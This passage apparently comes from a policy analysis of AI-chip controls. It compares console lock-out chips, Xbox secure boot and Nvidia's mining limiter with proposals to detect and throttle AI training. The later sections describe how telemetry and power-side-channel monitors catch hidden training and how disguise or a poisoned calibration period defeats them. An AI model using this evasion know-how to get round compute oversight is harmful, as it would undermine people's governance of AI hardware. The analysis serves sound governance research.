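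Nintendo could have reversed the arrangement, so that the main processor ran only while it kept receiving an approval signal from the lock. An owner might still have found a way to fake the signal, but that is harder than breaking a connection. However, any fault in the lock would then have stopped an honest customer's console from working, whereas some faults in the NES's lock would have passed unnoticed. An operating licence for an AI chip is meant to fail closed in the same way. The chip stops or slows down when nobody renews its permission, so the licence's designers have to accept the same risk to customers who have done nothing wrong.

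### When owners began doing this

The earliest known guide to disabling the lock in the NES is Mark's. Its revision 0.4 is dated 22 September 1997, nearly four years after Nintendo released a newer model without the lock. Mark knew about that model and told its owners that they didn't need the guide. Some owners may have disabled their locks earlier, while Nintendo and Atari Games were in court. Prado could suggest this by mentioning the owners' change straight after Tengen's chip, but gives no date for it.

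Earlier revisions presumably existed, and people who repair electronics do not always write down what they do. The information was also available. Mark cites two Nintendo patents, the earlier of which had been public since January 1989, and says he got what he needed from one of them. A patent has to explain how the invention works, so a reader can learn from it what happens when both chips have the same setting. Nintendo therefore gave up some secrecy with both of its legal protections. Registering the copyright put the program in a government office, where Atari Games got it by lying, and the patent made the chip's weak point public.

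The guide suggests that disabling the lock was still new to owners when Mark wrote it. He says he thought of three ways to defeat the lock and chose the simplest. He had made the change on one British console and had a report that it worked on an American one. In capital letters, he asked readers to write and tell him whether it worked on theirs, which he would probably not have needed to do if thousands of owners had already made the change. This is an inference from one document, but that document is the best contemporary evidence there is.

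Mark gave two reasons for disabling the lock. The first was to play unlicensed games that a particular console refused. In his case the change cancelled the effect of Nintendo's later revisions and so weakened the company's control, though by then AVE had closed and Tengen's parent had settled its dispute with Nintendo. The second was to play foreign games without what he called a clumsy adapter. Some of these still would not work with the lock disabled, because a game written for American televisions could freeze on a European console, or vice versa.

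He did not mention repair, which is now a common reason for disabling the lock. A disabled lock cannot reset the console when a dirty contact disrupts communication between the chips, so the flashing screen goes away. ConsoleMods considers the improvement exaggerated. Poor contacts can still spoil the game itself, and a game that runs with a bad connection may corrupt the player's saved progress. A working lock gives some accidental protection against this by keeping the game from starting.

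Owners who disabled the lock in their consoles probably did little to weaken Nintendo's control while it was still selling consoles with one. A publisher could not have built a business on customers willing to cut into their own machines, and unlicensed publishers did not have to, because their cartridges got past the lock on unmodified consoles. The modification mainly helped collectors and importers, and later people who wanted an old console to start reliably.

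### Why Nintendo left the chip out

Famiwiki's *AV Specification Family Computer* gives 15 October 1993 as the North American release date of the redesigned NES, the NES-101. The console loaded cartridges from the top instead of the front and had no lock-out chip, so it would run any electrically compatible cartridge.

Nintendo moved the slot because the spring-loaded front slot was unreliable, and it went back to a simpler arrangement. It does not appear to have explained publicly why it also removed the chip. ConsoleMods says this was "presumably to reduce costs", which is the usual guess. That is reasonable, since the NES-101 was a compact version of an ageing console, and leaving out a chip and its wiring saves some money on every unit. But nobody has produced a figure for the saving. Mark had heard that licensees paid about $9 for each chip, but that was the price Nintendo charged publishers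 and shows little about what the chip cost to make.

Nintendo may also have removed the lock to make the console more reliable. The lock needed good contacts on four extra lines, so removing it eliminated one cause of the fault that the new slot was meant to fix. This fits what is known about the redesign, but no document connects the lock's removal to the new slot. Famiwiki also notes that the NES-101 was similar to a revised version of the Famicom, which had never contained a lock. Nintendo may have wanted to keep the two machines alike, though this is also a guess.

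Legal pressure is a weaker explanation, because Nintendo kept putting a lock-out chip in the Super Nintendo, by then its main product. Atari Games' antitrust claims were still undecided in October 1993, and selling a console that accepted anyone's cartridges might have helped Nintendo in court. But if Nintendo had feared the case enough to give up the lock, it would have had more reason to remove it from the Super Nintendo.

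The Super Nintendo is also the best evidence against the idea that Nintendo dropped the chip because people had defeated it. *Disabling the Super NES/Super Famicom "Lockout Chip"* (Knibbs, 1997), a companion guide from the same website as Mark's and evidently by the same man, reports that the newer console used the same system. The chips he found in it carry copyright dates of 1990 and 1992, so Nintendo still thought locks worth designing or revising well after Tengen's imitation went on sale.

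More likely, the lock on the older console was no longer worth its cost. Most of the unlicensed publishers were gone or in legal trouble, and Nintendo was focused on a newer machine. Nintendo also kept some control, because millions of front-loading consoles, all built with locks, were still in use. A publisher that made cartridges without a key in 1994 could have sold them only to owners of the new model and to the few people who had disabled the lock in an old one. To reach everybody else, it still needed a key from Nintendo or a way past the lock. Nintendo had been unable to revise the old consoles when rivals jammed their locks, but those consoles continued to enforce its rule after it stopped building the lock into new ones.

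Nintendo could drop the chip because it had made the rule that consoles should refuse unapproved cartridges, it alone benefited from that rule, and nobody could object when it changed its mind. If a government required a similar control in AI chips, the manufacturer would also want cheaper and more reliable products, but the government, not the manufacturer, would lose if the control disappeared.

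Knibbs had heard that a few recent Super Nintendo games, including the European *Street Fighter Alpha 2*, malfunctioned on consoles with a disabled lock. He suggested that Nintendo might have changed the cartridge circuits to detect such consoles and interfere with the game. If he was right, Nintendo had found a way to act on consoles it had already sold, by putting the countermeasure in new games. But he was relying on second-hand reports, and he offered this only as one possible explanation.

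A later Nintendo patent, credited to Takeda and others, describes a system that authenticates the game program as well as the security chip, so a chip from an approved game would not be enough to run an unapproved one. Nintendo used lock-out chips in its next two cartridge-based home consoles, the Super Nintendo and the Nintendo 64, and Prado writes that it made them harder to clone each time. It did not stop using them until the GameCube in 2001, which used small discs.

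## How long later consoles resisted their owners

Microsoft launched its first games console, the Xbox, in November 2001. It checked the software itself instead of looking for a matching chip in the game, and the Xbox 360 (2005) and Xbox One (2013) did the same. Hackers broke the Xbox within nine months and the Xbox 360 in about four. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, so owners do not always defeat a built-in control quickly.

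Microsoft had a strong financial reason to control what its consoles ran. Huang (2002) estimated in *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, a conference talk on the Xbox's security, that the company lost $100 to $200 on each console and had to sell about 20 games to recover the loss. An owner who copied games, or who used the console as a cheap computer and bought no games, left Microsoft with that loss. Microsoft continued to subsidise its consoles. In the law review note *Game Over for Walled Gardens*, Gebhard-Koenigstein (2025) cites company documents in which Microsoft planned to spend $1.5 billion on these subsidies in 2021.

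### Four measures of resistance

The obvious measure is the time from a console's launch to the first public break, when somebody openly shows that it will run software or copies the maker has not approved. This can overstate how long the console held, because some people who find a flaw keep it to themselves. In October 2026 the Chinese games site 3DM relayed a report that a Google security engineer had found a flaw in Sony's PlayStation 5 and was keeping it quiet so that owners could go on installing the Linux operating system (*黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金*, 3DM, 2026). A hacker called Jordy found the same flaw with the help of generative AI and at first agreed not to report it. He told Sony, and collected $50,000, only after another researcher had also found it with AI and he feared losing the reward.

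A second measure is the cost and skill needed to break each device. An expert may spend years discovering a method, but the maker's sales depend more on what later owners must do to use it. A method that lets owners buy an ordinary-looking cartridge, as Tengen's customers could, costs the maker far more than one that requires a laboratory for every console.

It also matters whether the discovery is a class break, meaning that it defeats every device of the same kind, even if each device may still need some work. Tengen's imitation key was a class break because all the lock chips in a region accepted the same answers. If each console had required different answers, Atari Games would have had to start again for every customer.

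The last measure is whether the maker can repair devices it has already sold. Nintendo could not, so its diodes protected only new consoles. A maker that can update its consoles over a network may be able to fix a flaw in every connected one within days, provided the flaw is in a part that software can change.

### Signed software and secure boot

Microsoft's consoles use digital signatures, which were impractical for Nintendo in the 1980s. Microsoft creates each signature with a secret number, the private key. The console contains a related number, the public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them.

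Signature checking improves on the 10NES in two ways. Both of Nintendo's chips contained everything needed to produce the right answers, so a company that took one apart could learn to imitate it. A console that checks signatures contains only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. Each signature is also valid for only one exact program, so it can't be reused for another, as the Australian cartridge reused a licensed game's key chip.

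A signature is weaker than the 10NES in one respect, because a perfect copy of an approved game also has a valid signature. The 10NES would have refused a copy that came without a key chip. Console makers who want to stop copying therefore need separate evidence that the disc is an original.

The signature check is itself a program, and an owner could try to replace it with one that approves everything. The usual defense is secure boot, in which each program that runs as a device starts up verifies the next one before handing over control. mike_hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, describes how this works in the Xbox One. When the console gets power, a security processor runs a small program called the boot ROM, which the manufacturer has permanently fixed in the silicon. The boot ROM turns on just enough hardware to read a second program from ordinary storage, then verifies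 it. The second program does the same for a third, and so on up to the operating system and the games.

Secure boot is meant to fail closed, stopping start-up if a check fails, whereas the 10NES failed open. Microsoft can repair every program after the boot ROM by sending an update, but it cannot replace the boot ROM itself, so any mistake there remains for the life of the console.

### The Xbox and the Xbox 360

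The first Xbox had signed games and a chain of start-up checks, but Microsoft protected an early step in that chain with a cipher that used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Every Xbox contained that key, so extracting it from one console was enough for all of them. Huang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recovered it by recording signals as they passed between two chips, and estimated that a custom circuit board for the job would cost $50 to $100. Microsoft's modern signature system therefore depended on a shared secret inside hardware that anyone could buy, which had also been the weakness of the 10NES.

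Changing the key in new consoles would have meant redesigning a chip, which Huang described as slow and expensive. He suggested moving the first start-up code onto the main processor, where an owner could not easily observe it, but warned that attacks through the processor's power supply might still be possible. He thought a console didn't need perfect cryptography because an economic or legal barrier, such as Nintendo's obscure formats and patents, was enough of a deterrent.

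The Xbox 360 kept its first start-up code inside the main processor. In March 2006 hackers showed that they could get round this by altering the disc drive so that it reported copied discs as originals. The games were exact copies, so they still carried the signature showing Microsoft's approval, and the hackers did not have to forge one. The console verified the signature correctly but relied on the drive to report whether the disc was an original.

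Later methods also let owners run unapproved software on the Xbox 360, and these methods have kept getting easier long after shops stopped selling the console. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, describes a lasting modification, released that October, that requires no soldering or added chip. It works on older versions of the console with a suitable hard drive. Microsoft had fixed the relevant hardware in later versions, but this did not change the consoles it had already sold.

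| | NES (10NES) | Xbox | Xbox 360 | Xbox One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1985 | November 2001 | November 2005 | November 2013 |
| First public break | December 1988, after about 3 years | By August 2002, within 9 months | March 2006, after about 4 months | March 2026, after more than 12 years |
| Cost and skill per device | None for buyers of unlicensed cartridges; some electrical work to disable the chip | Moderate: extra hardware inside the console | Moderate: an altered disc drive; since October 2026, software alone on older versions | High: precise electronic work on each console |
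| Class break? | Yes, within each sales region | Yes, one key for all consoles | Yes, though later methods cover only some hardware versions | Yes, for the 2013 model only |
| Can the maker repair consoles already sold? | No | Not the key, which is fixed in a chip | Flaws in software, but not in hardware | Flaws in software, but not the 2026 break |

### The Xbox One's design and its first public break

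Tony Chen, Microsoft's security architect for the Xbox One, explained its design publicly in 2019. According to the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The Xbox One had by then gone almost six years without being modified in this way.

Chen explained his reasoning at another conference that year, which the engineering firm 3mdeb described in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*. Security on an ordinary computer protects the owner from outsiders, but on a games console the owner is the likely attacker, since he may want to cheat online or play without paying. Chen's team therefore trusted only the main chip, whose features were too small to alter at a reasonable price. They assumed the owner could replace the disc drive, hard drive or memory with something that imitated it, and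 could monitor or interfere with the signals on every pin of the chip.

According to 3mdeb, the team also wanted breaking the console to cost more than ten games, or about $600. An owner who would have to spend more than that to copy games would be better off buying them. This goal was much more modest than making the console unbreakable, and the team deliberately chose not to defend against some attackers. Chen assumed that nobody would spend thousands of dollars on the laboratory tools that chip manufacturers use to examine their own products.

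3mdeb adds that Chen described a group who had bought several Xboxes, worked through the chip layer by layer and defeated its protections. It is unclear from the brief account which model they attacked. If it was the Xbox One, a well-equipped team had defeated it within six years, and the twelve-year record covers only published attacks.

The design also limited the damage from any one mistake. Microsoft signed each layer of software separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, according to the abstract for RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen. Breaking one version therefore did not let someone read or run the next. In July 2024 two developers released a method that gave owners control of the part of the system that runs apps. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released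 Online* that it did not reach the part that runs games and so did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update and withdrew the app that the method relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). Counting this as the first public break shortens the console's record to ten years and eight months.

Gaasedelen presented a complete break in March 2026. He disturbed the main chip's power supply at chosen moments during start-up, so that the chip made errors and ran his code instead of Microsoft's. Huang had named power-supply attacks as a remaining danger 24 years earlier, and Microsoft had built in several defences against them. Because the attack targeted the boot ROM, no update can remove the weakness. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X.

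Hacking the Xbox One involved custom hardware and up to millions of automated trials to find reliable settings, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Repeating the hack would also require an owner to modify the circuit board, which TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* described as too difficult for mass use. That could change, since most of the trials went into finding the settings and other people need not repeat them. TechSpot reports speculation that somebody will produce an add-on chip to automate the procedure. mike_hearn thinks this is feasible, though a modified console might take a while to start.

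Microsoft would still have some control over such consoles. mike_hearn points out that its online service can recognise a 2013 model even if the modified software misreports everything else. The company could treat those machines with suspicion or block them from online play. That would also punish honest owners of the same model, and it would not affect someone who only plays copied games offline.

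### Why it lasted so long

Gaasedelen's success has not settled why nobody managed it earlier. Bruce Schneier, who had doubted in 2021 that anyone could build a hack-proof console, called the break "an impressive feat" in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). A blog post, *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), agrees that the engineering was good but argues that the console's best defence was that hardly anyone wanted to break it. (The post also mistakes the name of the method, Bliss, for the name of the hacker, so its details need some care.)

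It argues that demand was weak for two reasons. Pirates could get nearly all the console's games on an ordinary PC, so they had little to gain from the console. And hobbyists could run their own programs with Microsoft's permission, through a developer mode that cost $19 and ran unsigned apps, including emulators for games from older machines. There was also less enthusiasm for the console itself. In a ten-year retrospective, Inverse expected people to remember it as a disappointment.

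The developer mode doesn't explain the Xbox One's long resistance very well, because the dates don't fit. Microsoft released a preview of the mode on 30 March 2016 (Tuttle, 2016, *Xbox Talks UWP, Gaming on Windows 10, and Xbox Dev Mode*). The Xbox One had then been on sale for 28 months, longer than either the Xbox or the Xbox 360 had lasted before it was hacked. Windows Central's *Xbox Dev Mode turns any Xbox One console into a development kit* (2016) reports that Microsoft had promised such a mode in August 2013, before the console's launch, so some hobbyists may have been willing to wait. But the mode offered nothing to pirates, because a console in developer mode cannot play retail games, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*.

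The overlap with PCs better explains pirates' lack of interest, but the blog exaggerates it by claiming that every game Microsoft published is on Windows. The main story of *Halo 5*, one of the console's biggest exclusives, never came out for PC.

Weak demand also doesn't explain why Gaasedelen found the Xbox One so hard to attack. He had to build new instruments to see what the chip was doing. Even copying the boot ROM's code required reading it off the silicon with an electron microscope, and by mike_hearn's account the code contained no bugs. If the console had survived only because nobody tried, the first serious researcher should have found an easy way in. The 10NES, by contrast, did survive through lack of interest. The modification that disabled it was simple, but owners had never much needed it, and the earliest known guide dates from 1997, twelve years after the console's launch.

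The engineering probably explains why the Xbox One went unbroken in its early years, when Microsoft had most to lose, and why the eventual break was so hard. Weak demand for a hack better explains the later years. The 2013 hardware Gaasedelen attacked had not become weaker since its release, so a few more people with his skills and a reason to hurry might have broken it by 2018 or 2020. Nobody knows how many people tried, so the twelve years it lasted are a poor measure of the lock's strength.

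The distinction hardly mattered to Microsoft, which had replaced the Xbox One with a new generation in 2020 and had few sales left to protect by the time of the break.

### Stronger motives and cheaper attacks

The PlayStation 5 shows how quickly demand for jailbreaks can grow. Hackers had worked on Sony's consoles for years, but *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that their efforts grew sharply after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. A major jailbreak followed, and by October 2026 owners were posting about playing their old PlayStation 2 discs and pirating thousands of games. Sony had given people who liked owning discs a reason to side with the hackers, much as Nintendo's regional chips had given French players a reason to buy adapters. Barr thinks Microsoft has drawn less anger because it lets players turn their discs into digital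 licences.

AI tools arrived at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the surge came from Sony's announcement. They clearly reduce the labour of finding flaws. For example, at least two people separately used generative AI to find the PlayStation 5 flaw that Jordy sold to Sony. Hackers have also broken Nintendo's Switch 2, which went on sale in June 2025. In *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, Mirchandani (2026) reported in October 2026 that they had done so with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, though an ordinary owner could not use the result with one click.

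A small number of skilled people had to break the locks on older consoles by hand. A lock that would have taken them ten years to break may not last nearly so long now. Physical attacks like Gaasedelen's still need equipment, a workbench and a console to experiment on, so AI may help less with those than with finding flaws in software. AI tools can also help makers find flaws first, and Sony's $50,000 payment gave it the chance to repair consoles already in people's homes.

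### What the law added

Nintendo sued Atari Games under ordinary copyright and patent law, which could allow honest reverse engineering. Gebhard-Koenigstein lists three well-known court decisions that allowed it, one of them from the Atari Games case. He argues that reverse engineering has since become harder because consoles are more complicated, makers forbid it in their terms of use, and newer laws restrict it.

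The most important of those laws is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. It prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a game. It separately prohibits making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. A person can therefore break the law by getting past a lock even if they never copy a game.

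Console makers have used the ban on tools mostly against sellers. In 1999 Sony won an injunction against Gamemasters, a shop selling a device that let American PlayStations play games from Japan and Europe. Buyers might own genuine games, but the device bypassed the console's regional check. In 2006 a court ruled for Sony against Divineo, which sold modification chips (add-on chips that defeat a console's checks). Divineo argued that its customers could use the chips lawfully, for instance to run programs they had written themselves, but the court held that this did not excuse selling them.

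Criminal prosecutions have had mixed results. In 2010 federal prosecutors tried a California student, Matthew Crippen, for modifying Xbox 360s for money, but dropped the case during the trial. In 2022 a judge sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for his part in Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for bypassing the locks on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles.

Enforcement like this can make it harder to distribute a method of breaking a lock, though it does not strengthen the lock itself. It works best when owners need a physical product, because somebody has to manufacture it, advertise it and take payment. It works less well against free software from an anonymous author. The law may also discourage people from studying locks. Huang removed sensitive data from the public version of his slides and complained that the Act was a psychological threat to many American researchers.

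Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years that allow people to bypass locks for particular purposes. In 2012 the Librarian refused a general exemption for running unapproved software on consoles. In 2021 the Librarian granted a narrower one for owners who need to replace a broken disc drive, provided they restore the lock afterwards.

That exemption deals with a side effect of makers' efforts to block copied discs. Makers now pair each drive with its original circuit board so that nobody can substitute an altered drive. As a result, a console rejects even a genuine replacement from an identical machine, much as the 10NES sometimes rejected licensed games. iFixit's *Why Game Consoles Are Left Out of Right to Repair Laws* (2023) reports that 93% of the 91 repair shops it surveyed had trouble repairing consoles with broken drives. About two thirds had a backlog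 of old consoles they could not fix because of pairing. iFixit sells parts and campaigns for repair laws, so it has an interest in the result, but the mechanism isn't in dispute.

Right-to-repair laws, which require makers to supply parts, tools and instructions, might have helped owners. But the industry's trade body, the Entertainment Software Association, lobbied against including consoles, arguing that even a narrow requirement could quickly do severe damage. California and Oregon left consoles out of theirs. New York's law covers consoles but does not require makers to share anything in a way that conflicts with federal law, which includes section 1201.

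When iFixit checked, Microsoft no longer listed the Xbox One among the consoles it repairs in the United States. An owner with a broken drive may therefore lawfully bypass the pairing himself, but the exemption covers only that act. Selling him a tool to do it is still illegal.

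## Telling a forbidden use from a permitted one

A console lock blocks any program that lacks evidence of the maker's approval. This would hardly work for AI chips, whose owners write their own programs and change them constantly. Most proposed rules would forbid only certain uses, so the chip needs a measurable sign of a forbidden use.

Someone who wants to break the rule has an easier task on a general-purpose chip than on a console. He only has to make his program look like one of the many permitted uses, whereas on a console he has to make it look approved, as Tengen did.

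### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, Nvidia, the leading maker of both gaming graphics cards and AI chips, tried to restrict one use of a general-purpose chip. Gamers were struggling to buy its cards, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners repeat one calculation, called hashing, and faster cards earn more coins.

On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum at about half speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm, but the announcement did not list these attributes. Nvidia launched separate cards for miners the same day, so it also had a commercial reason to keep gamers and miners apart.

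According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said the limit relied on more than the driver. A "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in start-up software was supposed to prevent anyone from removing it.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally removed the mining limit on the RTX 3060, which could earn about $5 a day from mining without it. In March, the company released a test driver, version 470.05, containing internal code that switched the limit off in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia could not undo this because the driver carried the digital signature the cards checked for, had no expiry date, and had already reached too many people. Some other checks still worked, and the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

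| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without the full limit | 100% on the RTX 3060 in some configurations |
| Late May 2021 | Nvidia starts shipping RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards with the limit | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining program NBMiner partly overcomes the limit | 68–70% |
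| May 2022 | Mining company NiceHash overcomes it on most cards | 100%, or 90% on two newer models |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | None |
| October 2022 | Nvidia releases drivers without the limit | 100% on similar currencies |

Nvidia reinstated the RTX 3060's mining limit in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. That May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia was extending the limit to other models, which carried the label "Lite Hash Rate". The change did not affect cards that customers had already bought.

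The first public success against the wider limit came from the mining program NBMiner. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported on 15 August that it had raised mining speeds from 50% to between 68% and 70% of the cards' unrestricted speed. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* gives consistent figures for an RTX 3060 Ti, which could originally compute about 60 million hashes a second and now reached up to 41 million.

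NiceHash did not reach full mining speed until the following spring. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), dated 8 May, mentions independent confirmation of the result. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* (2022) adds that NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably so that Nvidia could not block it. Two newer models had a revised limiter, but NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on those later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

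Nvidia responded with another driver. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, describes an RTX 3060 that computed 25 million hashes a second with the new driver, compared with 46 million when fully unlocked. Unlike Nintendo, Nvidia could offer new software for hardware it had already sold, but it could not make owners install it, so miners could keep the old driver.

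Nvidia eventually lifted the limit itself, without mentioning the change in the driver's release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that a card owner had reached full speed with driver 522.25. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 75 million hashes a second with an older driver to more than 103 million. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* names a Linux driver that also lacked the limit.

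PC Gamer had to test with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, because Ethereum had replaced mining with another system a month earlier. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia had dropped the control to clear unsold cards. PC Gamer found this implausible because mining was no longer profitable even at full speed, and that seems the better argument. Like Nintendo with its chip, Nvidia dropped the control when the company no longer had much use for it.

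### The limiter as a precedent for AI chips

Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later cited the limiter in arguing for controls on AI chips. In a call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms, for which it planned to spend $2 million to $10 million, Longview wrote that Nvidia "restricts" mining on some of its cards. It gave this and the iPhone's block on apps from outside Apple's store as examples of rules that standard hardware security features already enforce, and said that similar systems could verify the uses of AI hardware. The call cites research from 2025, so Nvidia's drivers had lacked the limit for at least two years when Longview wrote it.

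The example shows that a chip company can recognise one kind of work, slow it down, and put the restriction into several products within months. It is poor evidence that such a restriction will last. On the cards that first shipped in late May 2021, the limiter held mining to half speed for less than three months, then to about 70% of full speed for nearly nine more. That may have been enough to deter some miners during the shortage, but the price of Ethereum and the supply of cards were also changing, so the limiter's effect is hard to isolate.

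Ethereum mining should also have been unusually easy to recognize, because every miner ran the same published algorithm and Nvidia objected to the calculation itself, regardless of who ran it or what they did with the coins. Even so, PC Gamer reports that miners could mine some other currencies at full speed, and could get a card's full performance by mining Ethereum and another currency at the same time.

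Longview's plans did not depend on an unbreakable chip. It also wanted to fund secure enclosures and teams to attack the designs, and it hoped to deter owners who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Miners, however, had little to fear from being caught, and NiceHash advertised its success. A data centre operator who faces inspections and the loss of future chips has more reason to be careful, so the limiter's failure does not show that controls would fail in data centres.

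### Recognising training

Training is AI's counterpart to the mining algorithm, and it differs physically from running a finished model. To answer a question, a chip passes the input through the model once for each fragment of text it produces. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program had no access to the model or its data. Across nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also misclassified about 3% of other work as training, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work, it would wrongly flag about 300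 of them at a time.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari later did so with 20 families of disguise, each time withholding one family from the classifier until the test. Accuracy still averaged above 90%, but it was only 43% against the hardest family, which mixed small training updates into ordinary question-answering. All these results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protection in the hardware.

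An inspector could avoid that assumption by measuring a chip's power use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single AI chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They distinguished training, question-answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The weight update in training was particularly easy to recognise because it briefly lowers power use. Disguising the training to avoid detection slowed it by 28% to 69%.

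*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) returned to an approach closer to a console's. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the current the chip draws during that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. A cheat then has to imitate the declared work rather than just avoid looking like training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

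If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, though, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and fail to flag it later. Kimpson used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who changes the disguise in response to the monitor.

A classifier can recognise a kind of work but cannot restrict it, so Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining theirs with hardware that slows particular kinds of work. This would be like Nvidia's limiter, but for training instead of mining. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when needed, but notes that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals.

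### Two questions to the same model

However, training is not harmful in itself, and much of the possible harm comes from using a finished model. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power and co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, has pointed out that no mechanism separates good AI from bad AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that this is because misuse depends on what people do with a result after the chip has computed it. A chip can separate two uses only if their computations differ technically.

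Suppose a rule forbids using a model to help with burglary. One person asks the model how to fit a lock to his front door, and another asks how to open the lock on his neighbour's. The chip loads the same weights for both and performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on different numbers. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each fragment of text, so a 500-fragment answer takes about 100 trillion operations in either case. Longer answers take more operations, but length does not reliably distinguish burglars' requests from householders'. Answering either question doesn't update the weights, so a detector for training would flag neither.

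The physical traces are not always identical. Some models use different parts for different pieces of text, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' words from the pattern of which parts were used. A control could also read the text directly, as many providers of hosted models do, and would probably tell these two questions apart. But it would then be a control on content, which reduces users' privacy and requires a second program to judge the words.

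If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question, the input, the computation and the answer can all be identical, and the only difference is what each man does afterward. No improvement in chip design would help distinguish the two uses. That would require other information, such as who the customer is or what he has asked before, which a hosting provider is more likely to have than a chip is. Heim's point therefore holds completely for a user's purpose, but less strictly for content, because software can sometimes judge content.

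### What a chip could measure instead

Rules for chips can use quantities that tend to correlate with danger. The most common is the amount of computation used to train a model, because models trained with more computation are usually more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US order required developers to report training that used more than 10^26 operations, until the government revoked the order in January 2025.

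Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but engineers designed them for finding faults, not for resisting an owner who wants to falsify them. Each chip's counters also cover only its own share of the total. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, but each has done only a ten-thousandth of the work, so somebody has to add up the counts and establish that they belong to the same model.

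Even an accurate total would be an "important, albeit not perfect" stand-in for capability, as IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* puts it. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. A threshold would also be useless against the burglar, because one of those chips could produce the answer in about a quarter of a second.

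Another measurable condition is how many chips work together over fast connections, since large training runs need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that this number could help verify developers' claims about their training runs. US export rules of October 2022 used related properties, and Nvidia responded by selling China nearly identical chips with slower connections. The government banned those too in 2023, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). A clear numerical limit is easy to check, but manufacturers can design chips to stay just below it.

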